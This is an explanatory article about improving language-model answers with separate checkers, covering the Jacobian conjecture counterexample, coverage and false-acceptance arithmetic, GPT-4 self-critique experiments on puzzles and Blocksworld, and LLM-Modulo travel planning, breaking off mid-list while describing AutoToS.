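# Correcting language model errors by checking candidate solutions, and where this fails

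## Why a solution can be easier to check than to find

A language model is a program, trained on a large body of text, that responds to a prompt by producing more text. On problems that need several steps of reasoning, it often produces answers that read well but are wrong. Developers can try to train a better model, or they can keep the same model and add a separate procedure to test each answer it proposes. If an answer fails the test, the system discards it or sends it back for another attempt. People have built such systems for puzzles, plans, computer programs and mathematical proofs. All of them assume that testing an answer takes less work, or is more reliable, than producing a correct one. How well that assumption holds varies greatly with the kind of problem. A recent example from algebra shows how well it can hold.

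### The Jacobian counterexample

On July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted on X a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. Alpöge had found it with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. The formula was 216 characters long, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*.

The conjecture concerns polynomial maps. In three dimensions, such a map takes a point (x, y, z) to another point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. Its nine partial derivatives give the rate at which each output coordinate changes with each input coordinate. The determinant of the three-by-three table of these derivatives, called the Jacobian determinant, measures how much the map stretches or squashes volume near a point. The map is reversible near any point where the determinant is not zero. According to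 the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map is reversible as a whole and its inverse is also a polynomial map.

Alpöge's map has these three coordinates, in the notation of Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*:

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

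Checking it takes two computations. One is to substitute the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) and confirm that the map sends all three to (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second point, xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, and the first coordinate is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The other two coordinates are just as quick to compute, and both are zero. The map therefore has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) to three different points.

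The other computation is the determinant. It is easy to calculate by eye at the origin, where only three of the nine derivatives are nonzero (1, 1 and 2) and the determinant is −2. The full check computes the determinant for general x, y and z. Every term containing a variable cancels, so the determinant is −2 everywhere. This takes a tedious page of algebra by hand, but a short Mathematica program, such as the one in Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution*, does it at once.

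The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new, called this "an extremely quick verification" and then counted the equations and unknowns in a blind search. A polynomial of degree 7 in three variables has 120 coefficients, so a map with three such components has 360 unknowns. Its determinant can have degree as high as 18, which means 1,330 coefficients, and all but the constant one must be zero. That gives 1,329 equations in 360 unknowns. (A copy of the post dated July 21 gives 1,299 and 120. The first is an arithmetic slip, and the second counts only one component.) A system with so many more equations than unknowns ordinarily has no solution unless there is a special reason for one. The actual map's components have degrees 7, 6 and 4, which still gives 679 equations in 239 unknowns.

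Trying maps one by one is also infeasible. Restricting each of the 360 coefficients to −1, 0 or 1 would still leave about 10¹⁷² maps to try, and the search would miss the map that works, which has coefficients as large as 12.

Tao's count is an argument only against brute-force search. The same post explains the map through a simple operation, multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them can be the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same product. With a suitable normalisation, a small change to one pair cannot swap the factors, so the operation is reversible close to each pair but three-to-one overall. The remaining step is to find a slice of the operation whose inputs amount to ordinary three-dimensional space, and Tao had no fully satisfying explanation for why one exists. By September, van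 den Essen (2026) had laid out a route that uses only very elementary mathematics, in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Van den Essen had worked on the conjecture since 1985, and wrote the note after seeing the answer. The right idea made the counterexample much easier to find, while checking it took the same work as before.

The check also did not depend on where the map came from. Van den Essen remarked that it was not at all clear how Alpöge had found it, but this did not delay anyone in checking it. In an entry dated July 20, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified the whole argument in Isabelle, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. They had AI help in writing the formal proof, which is harmless because Isabelle checks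 every step no matter who or what wrote it. A correct check can still leave mathematicians wanting an explanation. Akhil Mathew, the mathematician who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, that one can see the result is correct but would like "to be able to tell a story."

### Generators, checkers and witnesses

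The model that proposes candidate solutions is called the *generator*, and any procedure that accepts or rejects them is the *checker* (many papers call it a verifier). This division is older than language models. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), an essay on tacit knowledge, Herbert Simon argued in 1976 that a problem is well posed when there is a generator that produces candidates and a test that can be applied to any of them. Simon's example was Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Its generator and test are both easy to state, although nobody knew whether the conjecture was true.

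Alpöge's map, together with the points that collide, is a *witness*, meaning extra information that makes a claim quick to check. The bare statement that the Jacobian conjecture is false gives neither a reader nor a model anything to compute with. John D. Cook's *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) reports that, soon after the announcement, Cook asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before a counterexample turned up. Claude replied that no counterexample existed. It had not been given the map and answered from its training, so this was a failure of memory and is little evidence of how well the model would have done the algebra.

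Witnesses also differ in length, and a long one, such as a proof that runs to many pages, takes a lot of work to check. Anthropic reports that Claude used 60 subagents (copies of the model with separate tasks) to reach a result about the Riemann zeta function, and that 13 of them checked whether the arguments were correct.

A checker can pass a wrong candidate, which is a *false acceptance*, or reject a correct one, which is a *false rejection*. For example, if someone had tested Alpöge's map by computing the determinant only at the origin, the same test would falsely accept a map whose determinant is −2 there but different elsewhere. A *sound* checker never makes a false acceptance, but soundness alone isn't worth much, since a checker that rejects everything is sound. An *exact* checker makes neither error. For a given map and given points, the algebra above is exact when done in whole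 fractions.

A single accuracy figure can hide how often a checker accepts wrong solutions and how often it rejects correct ones. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) had GPT-4 judge 500 proposed colourings of graphs, where a colouring is correct if no two connected points share a colour. GPT-4 accepted 25 of the 382 wrong colourings and rejected 113 of the 118 correct ones. Its accuracy was 72%, lower than the 76% that a checker would have scored by always answering "wrong".

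### What complexity theory promises

Graph colouring is a standard example in computer science of a problem whose solutions seem easier to check than to find. There are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ ways to colour a graph of 100 points with three colours, but a program can check any one of them by going through the connections and confirming that the two ends of each have different colours.

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, which means the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence, called a witness, that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, NP includes the problem of whether a graph's vertices can be coloured with three colours so that no two adjacent vertices match, and the witness is such a colouring. Every problem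 in P is also in NP, because an algorithm that can solve a problem in polynomial time can confirm a "yes" without a witness. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems are outside P, and so are quick to check but slow to solve, but nobody has proved this. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trace the computational gap to P versus NP and call generating a solution "provably harder" than checking one for many problems, which is more than that theory has established.

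Even if P and NP are different, the difference concerns worst cases. It would mean that no algorithm is fast on *every* graph as graphs grow, but many graphs would still be easy to colour, including most of the small ones a person would put in a prompt. A colouring proves that three colours are enough, but there may be no short witness to show that they are not, and some problems lie outside NP. P and NP do not classify the Jacobian conjecture, because it is one question and not a family of questions of growing size. It resembles graph colouring in that a witness would be easy to check.

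### Three ways to use a checker

Stechly and colleagues ran the three procedures that most later work compares, on puzzles and planning problems with GPT-4 as the generator.

In *resampling*, the system asks the model the same question repeatedly, without mentioning earlier attempts, until the checker accepts an answer or the system reaches its limit on tries. The limits in the experiments were 15 and 25 tries.

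In a *repair loop*, a checker examines the candidate, and if it fails, the system adds the candidate and the checker's feedback to the prompt and asks the model for a corrected version. Stechly and colleagues varied the feedback: only that the answer was wrong, the first error (such as two connected points of the same colour), or every error. Each prompt included all the earlier failed attempts, so prompts grew with each round and the total amount of text to process rose roughly with the square of the number of rounds, whereas under resampling it rises in proportion to the number of tries.

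*Self-critique* is a repair loop in which the model that generates a solution also checks it. The model is prompted separately to judge whether its solution is correct and, if not, to identify what is wrong. The loop ends when the model judges the solution correct. The method is attractive because it needs no outside procedure and can therefore run on any question, including those for which nobody knows how to write a checker, but its verdicts are only as good as the model's judgement.

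### How far repeated tries can go

For resampling one can work out the gain in advance. Suppose the generator solves a given problem with probability p on each try. One try fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and so the chance that at least one is correct is

1 − (1 − p)^N

*Coverage* is the chance that at least one of N candidates is correct. If each candidate independently has a probability p = 0.2 of being correct, the chance that ten all fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, so coverage is 0.89. Reaching 99% coverage takes 21 tries at p = 0.2 and 459 at p = 0.01. In a blind search through 10¹⁷² maps, no practical N makes any difference, so even a fast checker needs a generator that does better than random guessing.

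The formula holds only if the tries are independent and all have the same p. Fresh samples from one prompt nearly meet these conditions on a single problem, but p differs between problems, and using the average p in the formula overestimates the success rate. If a model solves half of its problems with probability 0.4 and can never solve the other half, its average is 0.2, and ten tries will solve just under 50% of them instead of the 89% the formula gives. Something similar happened with the graphs. GPT-4 coloured 16% of them correctly on a single try, so the formula predicts 93% after 15 tries, but Stechly and colleagues measured 40%, and only 44% after 25 tries. In a repair loop, even the attempts at a single problem are not independent, because each prompt contains the earlier failures, which may steer the model towards a solution or keep it repeating the same mistake.

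Turning coverage into solved problems also requires a perfect checker, because coverage counts a correct candidate whether or not anyone picks it out. If the checker rejects a share r of the correct answers, the effective p falls to p(1 − r). At the rate at which GPT-4 rejected correct colourings, a p of 0.2 falls to less than 0.01, and ten tries succeed about 8% of the time, even if the checker never accepts a wrong answer. False acceptances limit the share of accepted answers that are correct. More tries cannot raise that limit, because the loop stops at the first candidate that passes, right or wrong.

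The theoretical advantage of checking over finding is defined for algorithms. A program that compares colours along each connection is exact and takes little computation because it carries out only those comparisons. A language model that reads the same graph and colouring may or may not carry them out. Stechly and colleagues doubted that the complexity argument applies to language models at all, because if a model works by something like approximate retrieval from its training text, the number of steps an ideal algorithm needs should hardly matter. Davidson and colleagues give a different reason to expect checking to be easier, at least for facts. A verdict is a choice among a few words, while an answer is a whole sequence in which every step can go wrong. They distinguish this factual gap from computational gaps, and both from aesthetic ones, where a judge can recognise good writing without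 being able to produce it. GPT-4's record on colourings is evidence against such an advantage, but it comes from one old model on one task. Experiments are needed to find out whether the advantage carries over when a language model does the checking, and the answer may differ for a puzzle, a proof and a research proposal.

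## Puzzles with exact checkers

The 500 colourings that GPT-4 judged badly came from a larger experiment with four kinds of puzzle. Each kind has an exact checker, so a program can mark every answer and every verdict a model gives on one. Experimenters can then tell whether a failure came from generating an answer or from judging it, which is much harder with essays or holiday plans.

The work began as a test of claims that a language model can improve by reflecting on its own failures. *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested this on graph colouring. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2025), the conference version of the 2024 preprint, covers all four puzzles and corrects a few of the preprint's error counts. The experiment used the June 2023 version of GPT-4,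 so its scores are weak evidence of what a current model can do. It is still worth studying because it varied the checker and the feedback separately.

### Four puzzles and three checkers

The goal in the Game of 24 is to write an arithmetic expression that uses each of four given whole numbers once and equals 24. The checker evaluates the expression with SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, and checks that it uses the right numbers.

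A checker whose arithmetic is exact can still reject a correct answer, because it first has to find the expression in the model's free-text reply. In one run that Stechly and colleagues print, the numbers were 1, 1, 4 and 6, which multiply to 24. GPT-4's third reply contained a correct expression, (6 / (1 / 4)) × 1, but put it after a sentence of explanation, although the prompt required the answer first. The checker rejected the reply as malformed. GPT-4 then dropped the "× 1", and the checker rejected the shorter expression because it used only one of the two 1s. GPT-4 needed eight tries in all.

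The graph colouring test set was 100 small planar graphs (graphs that can be drawn without any lines crossing). The prompt gave the smallest number of colours needed. The checker is a short loop that compares the colours of the two points joined by each connection. One of the printed graphs has 14 points and 17 connections, so checking a colouring takes 17 comparisons.

Blocksworld is a standard test problem in research on automated planning. A hand moves blocks one at a time, and the task is to list the actions that turn one arrangement into another. The hand can pick up a block from the table, unstack it from another block, put it down on the table, or stack it on another block. It can only take a *clear* block, which is one with nothing on top of it. Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with different words. Picking up a block is called "attacking" it, a clear block has "province",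 and a block that sits on another "craves" it. The prompt states all the rules, so the logic is unchanged.

The checker for both versions is VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox (2004) developed for the International Planning Competition, where it checked several thousand plans. VAL reads problems in PDDL, the standard language for describing planning problems. A PDDL description lists each action's *preconditions*, which are the facts that must hold before it, and its *effects*, which are the facts it makes true or false. VAL starts from the initial state, checks the first action's preconditions, applies its effects to get the next state, and repeats this for each remaining action. A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when it is applied and the final state satisfies the goal.

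VAL can also check plans in which quantities change continuously, such as the charge in a battery, but it has to solve differential equations to do so. Checking a Blocksworld plan takes only a single pass through its actions. Calling VAL sound assumes that its code follows the rules of PDDL correctly and that the PDDL description matches the problem.

### One plan, step by step

In another printed run, the orange block starts on the yellow block, which is on the red block, and the blue block is on the table by itself. The goal is a tower with orange at the bottom, then red, blue and yellow. GPT-4's first plan had twelve actions. Working through them as VAL does gives these states, with each stack written from the bottom up.

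| Step | Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | red–yellow–orange; blue |
| 1 | Unstack orange from yellow | red–yellow; blue; hand holds orange |
| 2 | Put down orange | red–yellow; blue; orange |
| 3 | Unstack yellow from red | red; blue; orange; hand holds yellow |
| 4 | Stack yellow on orange | red; blue; orange–yellow |
| 5 | Pick up blue | red; orange–yellow; hand holds blue |
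| 6 | Stack blue on red | red–blue; orange–yellow |
| 7 | Unstack yellow from orange | red–blue; orange; hand holds yellow |
| 8 | Stack yellow on blue | red–blue–yellow; orange |
| 9 | Pick up red | Fails: red is not clear |

Picking up a block has three preconditions: the hand is empty, the block is on the table, and the block is clear. At step 9 the hand is empty and the red block is on the table, but the blue block is on top of it. In the experiment's wording for VAL's feedback, the step 9 action "pick up the red block" has the unmet precondition "the red block is clear". With yes-or-no feedback, GPT-4 would have learned only that the plan was invalid.

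In this run GPT-4 checked its own plans. It rejected the first plan for a false reason. Its objection to step 7 was that the blue block was on the yellow one, but the blue block was on the red one. The second plan tried to stack the orange block on the red one while the blue block was still on red, and GPT-4 correctly criticized this. Every action in the third plan was possible, but the final stack, from the bottom up, was red, blue, orange and yellow. This met only one of the three goal conditions, that blue be on red. VAL would have reported the other two as unmet, but GPT-4 wrongly accepted the plan, and the run ended.

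VAL's developers had also found that people need more than a bare rejection to repair a plan. VAL's simplest mode reports only that the plan failed, and a more detailed mode names the action that failed. The developers then added advice on which condition must become true, but not on which action would achieve it. *Plan Validation and Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Operations* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2005) applied this to Beagle 2, a Mars lander. A sample plan used the microscope on a rock without focusing it first. Only one action could fix that, so the system proposed adding it, but that action also had an unmet precondition. The developers deliberately left such problems for the next round so that a human operator could step in. The person acts as the generator in this repair loop, and even precise feedback may take several rounds because a fix can introduce a new fault.

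### What each procedure gained

Stechly and colleagues ran every procedure on 100 puzzles of each kind. The repair loops ran for at most 15 rounds. The scores below are the percentages of puzzles solved.

| Procedure | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single try | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| Most common of 15 answers | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |
| Self-critique | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
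| Exact checker, yes-or-no feedback | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Exact checker, first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Exact checker, all errors | – | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| Exact checker, 15 resamples | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Exact checker, 25 resamples | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |

(An appendix gives the Mystery Blocksworld score with first-error feedback as 6 instead of 8.)

Taking the most common of 15 answers did about as well as a single try. The extra tries helped only when something could identify the correct ones. With an exact checker, every procedure beat the single try. The remaining failures were puzzles for which GPT-4 never produced an acceptable answer within the limit.

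Resampling with an exact checker also nearly matched Tree of Thoughts, a much more elaborate method in which a search program asks the model to propose and rate partial solutions. Tree of Thoughts had scored 74% on the same Game of 24 puzzles. Stechly and colleagues estimated that it used the equivalent of about 150 ordinary queries per puzzle, so they asked GPT-4 each question up to 150 times and reached 70%.

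### Why self-critique did so badly

On graph colouring, self-critique cut the score from 16% to 2%. GPT-4 had rejected nearly every correct colouring in the separate test of its verdicts, and at that rate it would accept fewer than one of the 16 correct first tries. The generator receives feedback about nonexistent errors in the others and changes them. The final answer is then the first later colouring GPT-4 accepts, or the last one it produces before the limit.

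GPT-4's acceptances were also poor evidence that a colouring was correct. It accepted 4% of the correct colourings and 7% of the wrong ones, so a colouring it accepted was, if anything, less likely to be correct than one it had not judged. If a generator is right 16% of the time, those rates imply that only about 11% of accepted colourings would be correct. This share is the *precision ceiling*, which more tries cannot raise.

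GPT-4 referred to connections that did not exist when it criticised 72 of 100 correct colourings. In a printed run on the 14-point graph, its second colouring had a single conflict, between points 3 and 11, and changing the colour of point 3 would have solved the puzzle. GPT-4 missed this conflict and listed three others, all between points that were not connected. Its next colouring had two conflicts, and after 15 rounds of criticism it had still not found a correct colouring.

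False rejections were also the main problem in Mystery Blocksworld, as these error rates show. The last two columns are for a prompt that told GPT-4 to reason step by step before giving its verdict.

| Puzzle | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Wrong accepted, step by step | Correct rejected, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10% | 21% | 0.2% | 4% |
| Graph colouring | 7% | 96% | 11% | 60% |
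| Blocksworld | 19% | 15% | 8% | 24% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97% | 3% | 73% |

The paper also reports that GPT-4's overall accuracy as a checker in Blocksworld was 72%, but its counts of 64 false acceptances and 24 false rejections in 500 verdicts imply an accuracy of 82%.

False rejections explain less in the Game of 24. With self-critique, the score fell from 5% to 3%, a difference of only two puzzles, whereas an exact checker raised it above 35%. One likely reason self-critique didn't help is that GPT-4 was worse at judging its own attempts, with 71% accuracy against 87% overall. Few of those attempts were correct, so most of the mistakes were probably false acceptances, which end the loop with a wrong answer. GPT-4's feedback could also be misleading. For the numbers 2, 5, 8 and 11, it recommended (11 − 2) × 5 + 8 as the correct expression, which equals 53.

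Step-by-step reasoning nearly removed the problem in this puzzle. GPT-4's accuracy as a checker rose to 99%, and it solved 32% of the puzzles with self-critique, close to the 38% with SymPy and first-error feedback. So a model can check its own solutions when its verdicts are accurate enough. The longer verdicts took 17 times as many output tokens (the units of text a model produces) and more than doubled the cost of checking.

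The same change did not help with graph colouring, where the score fell to 0%. That is lower than the error rates imply. If GPT-4 accepted 40% of correct colourings, it should have kept about six of the 16 correct first tries. GPT-4 may have judged colourings less accurately inside the loop than in the separate test, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

In Blocksworld, self-critique raised the score from 40% to 55%. In a separate test, GPT-4 judged 100 of its own plans and accepted 53 of the 55 valid ones and 17 of the 45 invalid ones. At those rates, self-critique keeps almost all the valid plans and prompts another attempt for more than half of the invalid ones. If 40% of generated plans are valid, the same rates limit the share of accepted plans that are valid to about 63%, not far above the 55% reached.

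### Whether the content of feedback matters

Stechly and colleagues concluded that the content of the feedback made little difference, and that most of the gain came from having enough guesses and a sound checker. Their results support this for three of the four puzzles. In the Game of 24, telling GPT-4 what its expression equalled raised the score from 36% to 38%. In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, scores were slightly lower with more detailed feedback. With only 100 puzzles, differences of a few points can easily be due to chance.

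The paper's claim of "very little difference" between the kinds of feedback is wrong for Blocksworld. Naming the first failed action and its unmet precondition raised the score from 60% to 87%. The standard error of that difference is about six points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Resampling solved 68% with the same limit of 15 tries and 72% with 25. The paper also claims that plain resampling keeps most of the benefit, but this holds only loosely here, since 15 resamples gained 28 points over a single try and first-error feedback gained 47.

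In the yes-or-no condition, GPT-4 received all its earlier failed plans but no reasons for the failures, and it scored 60%, no better than when it was asked afresh. The improvement therefore came from the reasons, not from the list of failed plans.

In the Blocksworld self-critique test, GPT-4 reached 55% as its own checker, close to the 60% achieved with yes-or-no feedback from VAL. The much larger gap to 87% probably comes from the quality of the explanations. Given 100 plans that contained an impossible action, GPT-4 rejected 70 but named the right action and precondition for only 8. Of its own plans, 40 contained an impossible action, and it rejected 25 of these but explained none of them correctly.

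It is less certain why feedback helped in Blocksworld and not elsewhere. Some errors are easier to repair than others. If the red block is not clear, the obvious repair is to move whatever is on it. But recolouring a point to fix one connection can break another, and knowing that an expression equals 18 does little to help find one that equals 24. This does not seem to explain the whole difference, because feedback had no visible benefit in Mystery Blocksworld, where the repairs are the same and VAL gave the same information in different words. GPT-4 apparently had to understand the situation fairly well before it could use a correct diagnosis.

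Resampling is the baseline that a repair loop has to beat. It needs no feedback and its prompts do not grow, so 25 resamples may use less compute than 15 rounds of repair. A repair loop is worth using if it solves more instances of the problem in question than resampling does with the same compute.

### The approximate-retrieval argument

Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, argues more fully that complexity theory is irrelevant to language models. A model learns to predict the next word from the words before it. According to Kambhampati, it answers a question by reconstructing a probable continuation from patterns in its training text. He calls this *approximate retrieval* because, unlike a database, the model may mix pieces of different texts and may not return any of them exactly.

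According to Kambhampati, a language model produces a probable answer whether it is asked for a graph colouring or for a verdict on one, without searching for the colouring or running the loop that checks it. The fact that the loop is short is therefore no reason to expect the verdict to be more reliable. People sometimes catch their own mistakes, but Kambhampati sees no basis for assuming that language models can. He suspects that the belief in self-correction lasted because many reports of self-improvement concerned tasks such as essay writing, where nobody can write a sound checker that would expose a bad critique.

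His main evidence is the effect of changing the names. Ordinary planning programs have no trouble with the renamed problems, because they use only the logical structure. GPT-4's score on a single try fell from 40% in Blocksworld to 4% in Mystery Blocksworld. As a checker, it rejected 15% of valid plans in Blocksworld and 97% in Mystery Blocksworld. In one printed run, it rejected a plan after wrongly claiming that the initial conditions lacked the fact "province object b". The plan was invalid, but the error was two steps later.

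These results are strong evidence that GPT-4 relied heavily on familiar words, both to make plans and to check them, but weaker evidence that it was only retrieving. A system that reasoned imperfectly, and used familiar words to keep track of the blocks, would also do worse when the words became nonsense. In Kambhampati's proposed design, LLM-Modulo, models suggest solutions and outside checkers certify them. This requires only that the checkers be reliable, whether or not the models can reason.

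GPT-4's record as a checker is mixed evidence too. The colouring results fit the argument well, since the check is a trivial loop and GPT-4's verdicts were worthless. But the basic prompt asked for a verdict without working, so GPT-4 could not write out the comparisons that make the check easy. When it did write out its working in the Game of 24, it made very few errors as a checker, although it solved only 5% of the puzzles on a single try. Complexity theory would suggest such an advantage, because evaluating an expression takes three operations, while finding one takes a search. The comparison is imperfect because the solving test used harder puzzles on average and did not ask for working. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that the amount of work in a task makes no difference to a language model.

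In a later experiment at Google DeepMind, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) made the model's check resemble VAL's. As described in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, they gave the model the formal definition of each action and told it to go through the plan in order, checking the preconditions and working out the next state. On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, self-critique without an outside checker in the loop raised the score of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model, from 49.8% to 89.3%. The researchers used VAL only to mark the final plans and to check the worked examples in some prompts. When the model judged each plan five times and took the majority verdict, it did almost as well as with VAL inside the loop.

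Both the model and the planning prompts differed from those in the GPT-4 experiment, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the checking method. It still rules out the general claim that language models cannot usefully check their own plans. The model's ability also mattered, since Gemma 2 27B, a smaller Google model, showed no improvement on Blocksworld with the same method.

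## Planning with outside critics, and models that now plan alone

For Blocksworld, VAL can check everything that matters about a plan. Many practical plans have to meet several kinds of requirements that no single program can check. A holiday, for example, has to fit a budget and a flight timetable, and it should also suit the traveller. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) worked out the LLM-Modulo design for such problems in *Position*. They argued that language models cannot plan by themselves but are useful as a source of guesses.

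### The parts of LLM-Modulo

LLM-Modulo is a repair loop with several checkers, called *critics*. A language model reads the request and writes a candidate plan. Most critics cannot parse ordinary prose, so a *reformatter*, usually another call to a language model, converts the plan into the format each critic needs, such as PDDL for VAL.

*Hard* critics check whether a plan is correct, including whether each action is possible at its point in the plan, whether the timing works and whether there are enough resources. They can be validators like VAL, simulators or unit tests. *Soft* critics assess style and preferences, such as whether a robot's behaviour would make sense to the people around it. A language model can serve as a soft critic but not as a hard one, because the system's guarantee of correctness comes from the hard critics. A plan counts as valid once all the hard critics accept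 it, even if a soft critic still rejects it.

A *meta-controller* collects the critics' objections and writes the next prompt. It can include every objection, one at a time, or a summary, or it can ask for a different kind of plan so that the model does not keep making similar guesses. Some critics suggest a change as well as naming a fault.

Experts help write the formal description of each new domain, and users fill in missing details of each new problem. The design keeps people out of the loop between the model and the critics, partly to save their time and partly because someone who prompts a model repeatedly may steer it to the right answer without noticing. The owner of the horse Clever Hans did this when the horse seemed to do arithmetic.

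Even with sound hard critics, the loop may find very few plans. With VAL as the critic and up to 15 rounds, it solved 82% of problems in Blocksworld and 70% in Logistics, a package-delivery domain, but only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld, because the model rarely guessed a plausible plan.

Kambhampati and colleagues concede that an ordinary planning program can use orders of magnitude less computation when a problem fits its input language. But developers can add critics one at a time, including for requirements that a planner's language cannot express. They compare this to mission planning at NASA, where each specialist can say only that they have no objection to a plan.

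### Who writes the domain model

VAL needs a *domain model*, the PDDL file that sets out the rules for each action. In LLM-Modulo, a language model drafts this file, and human experts correct and approve it. They do this once per domain, which takes much less work than reviewing every plan, but a mistake they miss can affect any later verdict.

Suppose the draft omits the rule that the hand must be empty before it unstacks a block. VAL will then accept plans in which the hand takes a second block while holding the first. These are false acceptances, even though VAL's code is working correctly. If the draft instead contains a precondition that does not exist in reality, VAL will reject workable plans, and its feedback will steer the model away from them. The model cannot correct either mistake by trying more plans.

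Models do make this kind of mistake. In *Automating Thought of Search*, Cao, Katz and colleagues asked models to write the rules of Blocksworld as program code. GPT-4o-mini and two Llama models left out the check for an empty hand, so their programs allowed a block to be unstacked while the hand already held another. The new block replaced the held one, which disappeared.

The goal can also be wrong. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models on goals that video game testers had written informally. All six translated more than 92% of the goals correctly, and the best reached 96%. When a translation is wrong, VAL would still certify a plan that achieves the wrong goal.

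### The travel-planning test

*Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (Gundawar, Verma and colleagues, 2024) tested the design on 180 requests from TravelPlanner, a benchmark for planning multi-day trips. One request was for a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for one person with a budget of $1,400. The prompt supplied the relevant flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions, so the model did not have to look anything up.

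Format critics ran first, because the others could not read a malformed itinerary. Commonsense critics then checked, for example, whether the itinerary was complete and included different restaurants. Hard-constraint critics checked the budget, room type, cuisine and transport. The controller added all the problems the critics found to the original prompt, for up to ten rounds.

With the full set of critics, GPT-4-Turbo's success rate rose from 4.4% to 20.6%, or from 8 trips to 37. GPT-3.5-Turbo went from no successful trips to nine. It succeeded on five with only the commonsense critics, three with only the hard critics, and two with only the format critics. These numbers are too small to rank the critics, but they suggest the full set works better than any one group.

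The success rates are low because an itinerary has to pass every test. GPT-4-Turbo's final itineraries passed 89% of the individual commonsense tests, but only 41% of the itineraries passed all of them, 39% met every hard constraint, and 21% did both.

*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024), a longer follow-up, states that the critics reused the benchmark's scoring code, so any itinerary that passed the critics was certain to pass the benchmark. A real travel company would have no such code and would have to decide what to check.

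Language models can help write the critics. Given each critic's purpose and the available data, GPT-4-Turbo wrote code that matched the existing critics after small corrections, mostly to syntax and function calls. But the researchers already knew which critics they needed and had working versions to compare the code with.

A critic that checked only flights and prices would accept a hotel without step-free access for a disabled traveller who needs it. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newer travel benchmark, can score such unstated needs exactly, because its designers wrote a table of the facilities that each of 13 types of traveller requires. GPT-5.6 produced a fully satisfactory plan for only 46.2% of 533 solvable requests. Its main weakness was needs that the request implied but did not state. It met these on 46.3% of the tasks that had them, and every other kind of requirement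 on at least 86.7%.

Better generators gained more from the same kind of loop. With ten rounds of criticism, GPT-4o rose from 8% to 24% on TravelPlanner. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, rose from 10% to 65%. The cost of planning its 180 trips rose from $68 to $432.

Besides passing on critics' feedback, the controller can edit the prompt. In one experiment by Gundawar and colleagues, it deleted rooms from the prompt after a critic rejected them, so the model could not choose them again. This raised GPT-4o's score from 21% to 36%. In calendar scheduling, GPT-4o-mini did better when told about the first clash than when told only that the time was unsuitable. Listing every clash helped no more than giving the first one. GPT-4 had shown much the same pattern in Blocksworld.

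The answer key may also be faulty. The calendar task came from a benchmark called Natural Plan, which accepted only one answer per problem even though some problems had several. It therefore rejected some correct answers until Gundawar and colleagues rewrote the scoring.

Natural Plan's trip-planning task has a less obvious difficulty. One example in the prompt asks for ten cities in 21 days, but the ten stays add up to 30 days. The request is possible only if each of the nine travel days counts towards both the city the traveller leaves and the one they reach. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, found that GPT-5 lost marks because it counted a travel day only towards the city of departure. They call the benchmark's convention ambiguous. The arithmetic in this example allows only one reading, but a person writing the domain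 model could easily make the same mistake.

### Writing the search instead of the plan

In the loops described so far, the model has to guess a new solution for every problem. With AutoToS, Cao and colleagues' method, the model instead writes two short functions once for a whole domain. The *successor function* takes a state and lists every state that one action can reach. The *goal test* checks whether a state meets the goal. An ordinary search program then uses them to solve any problem in the domain, with no further calls to the model.

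The Game of 24 is a simple example. A state is the list of numbers still available, and an action replaces two of them with their sum, difference, product or quotient. AutoToS corrects the functions in stages:

1. The model writes both functions.
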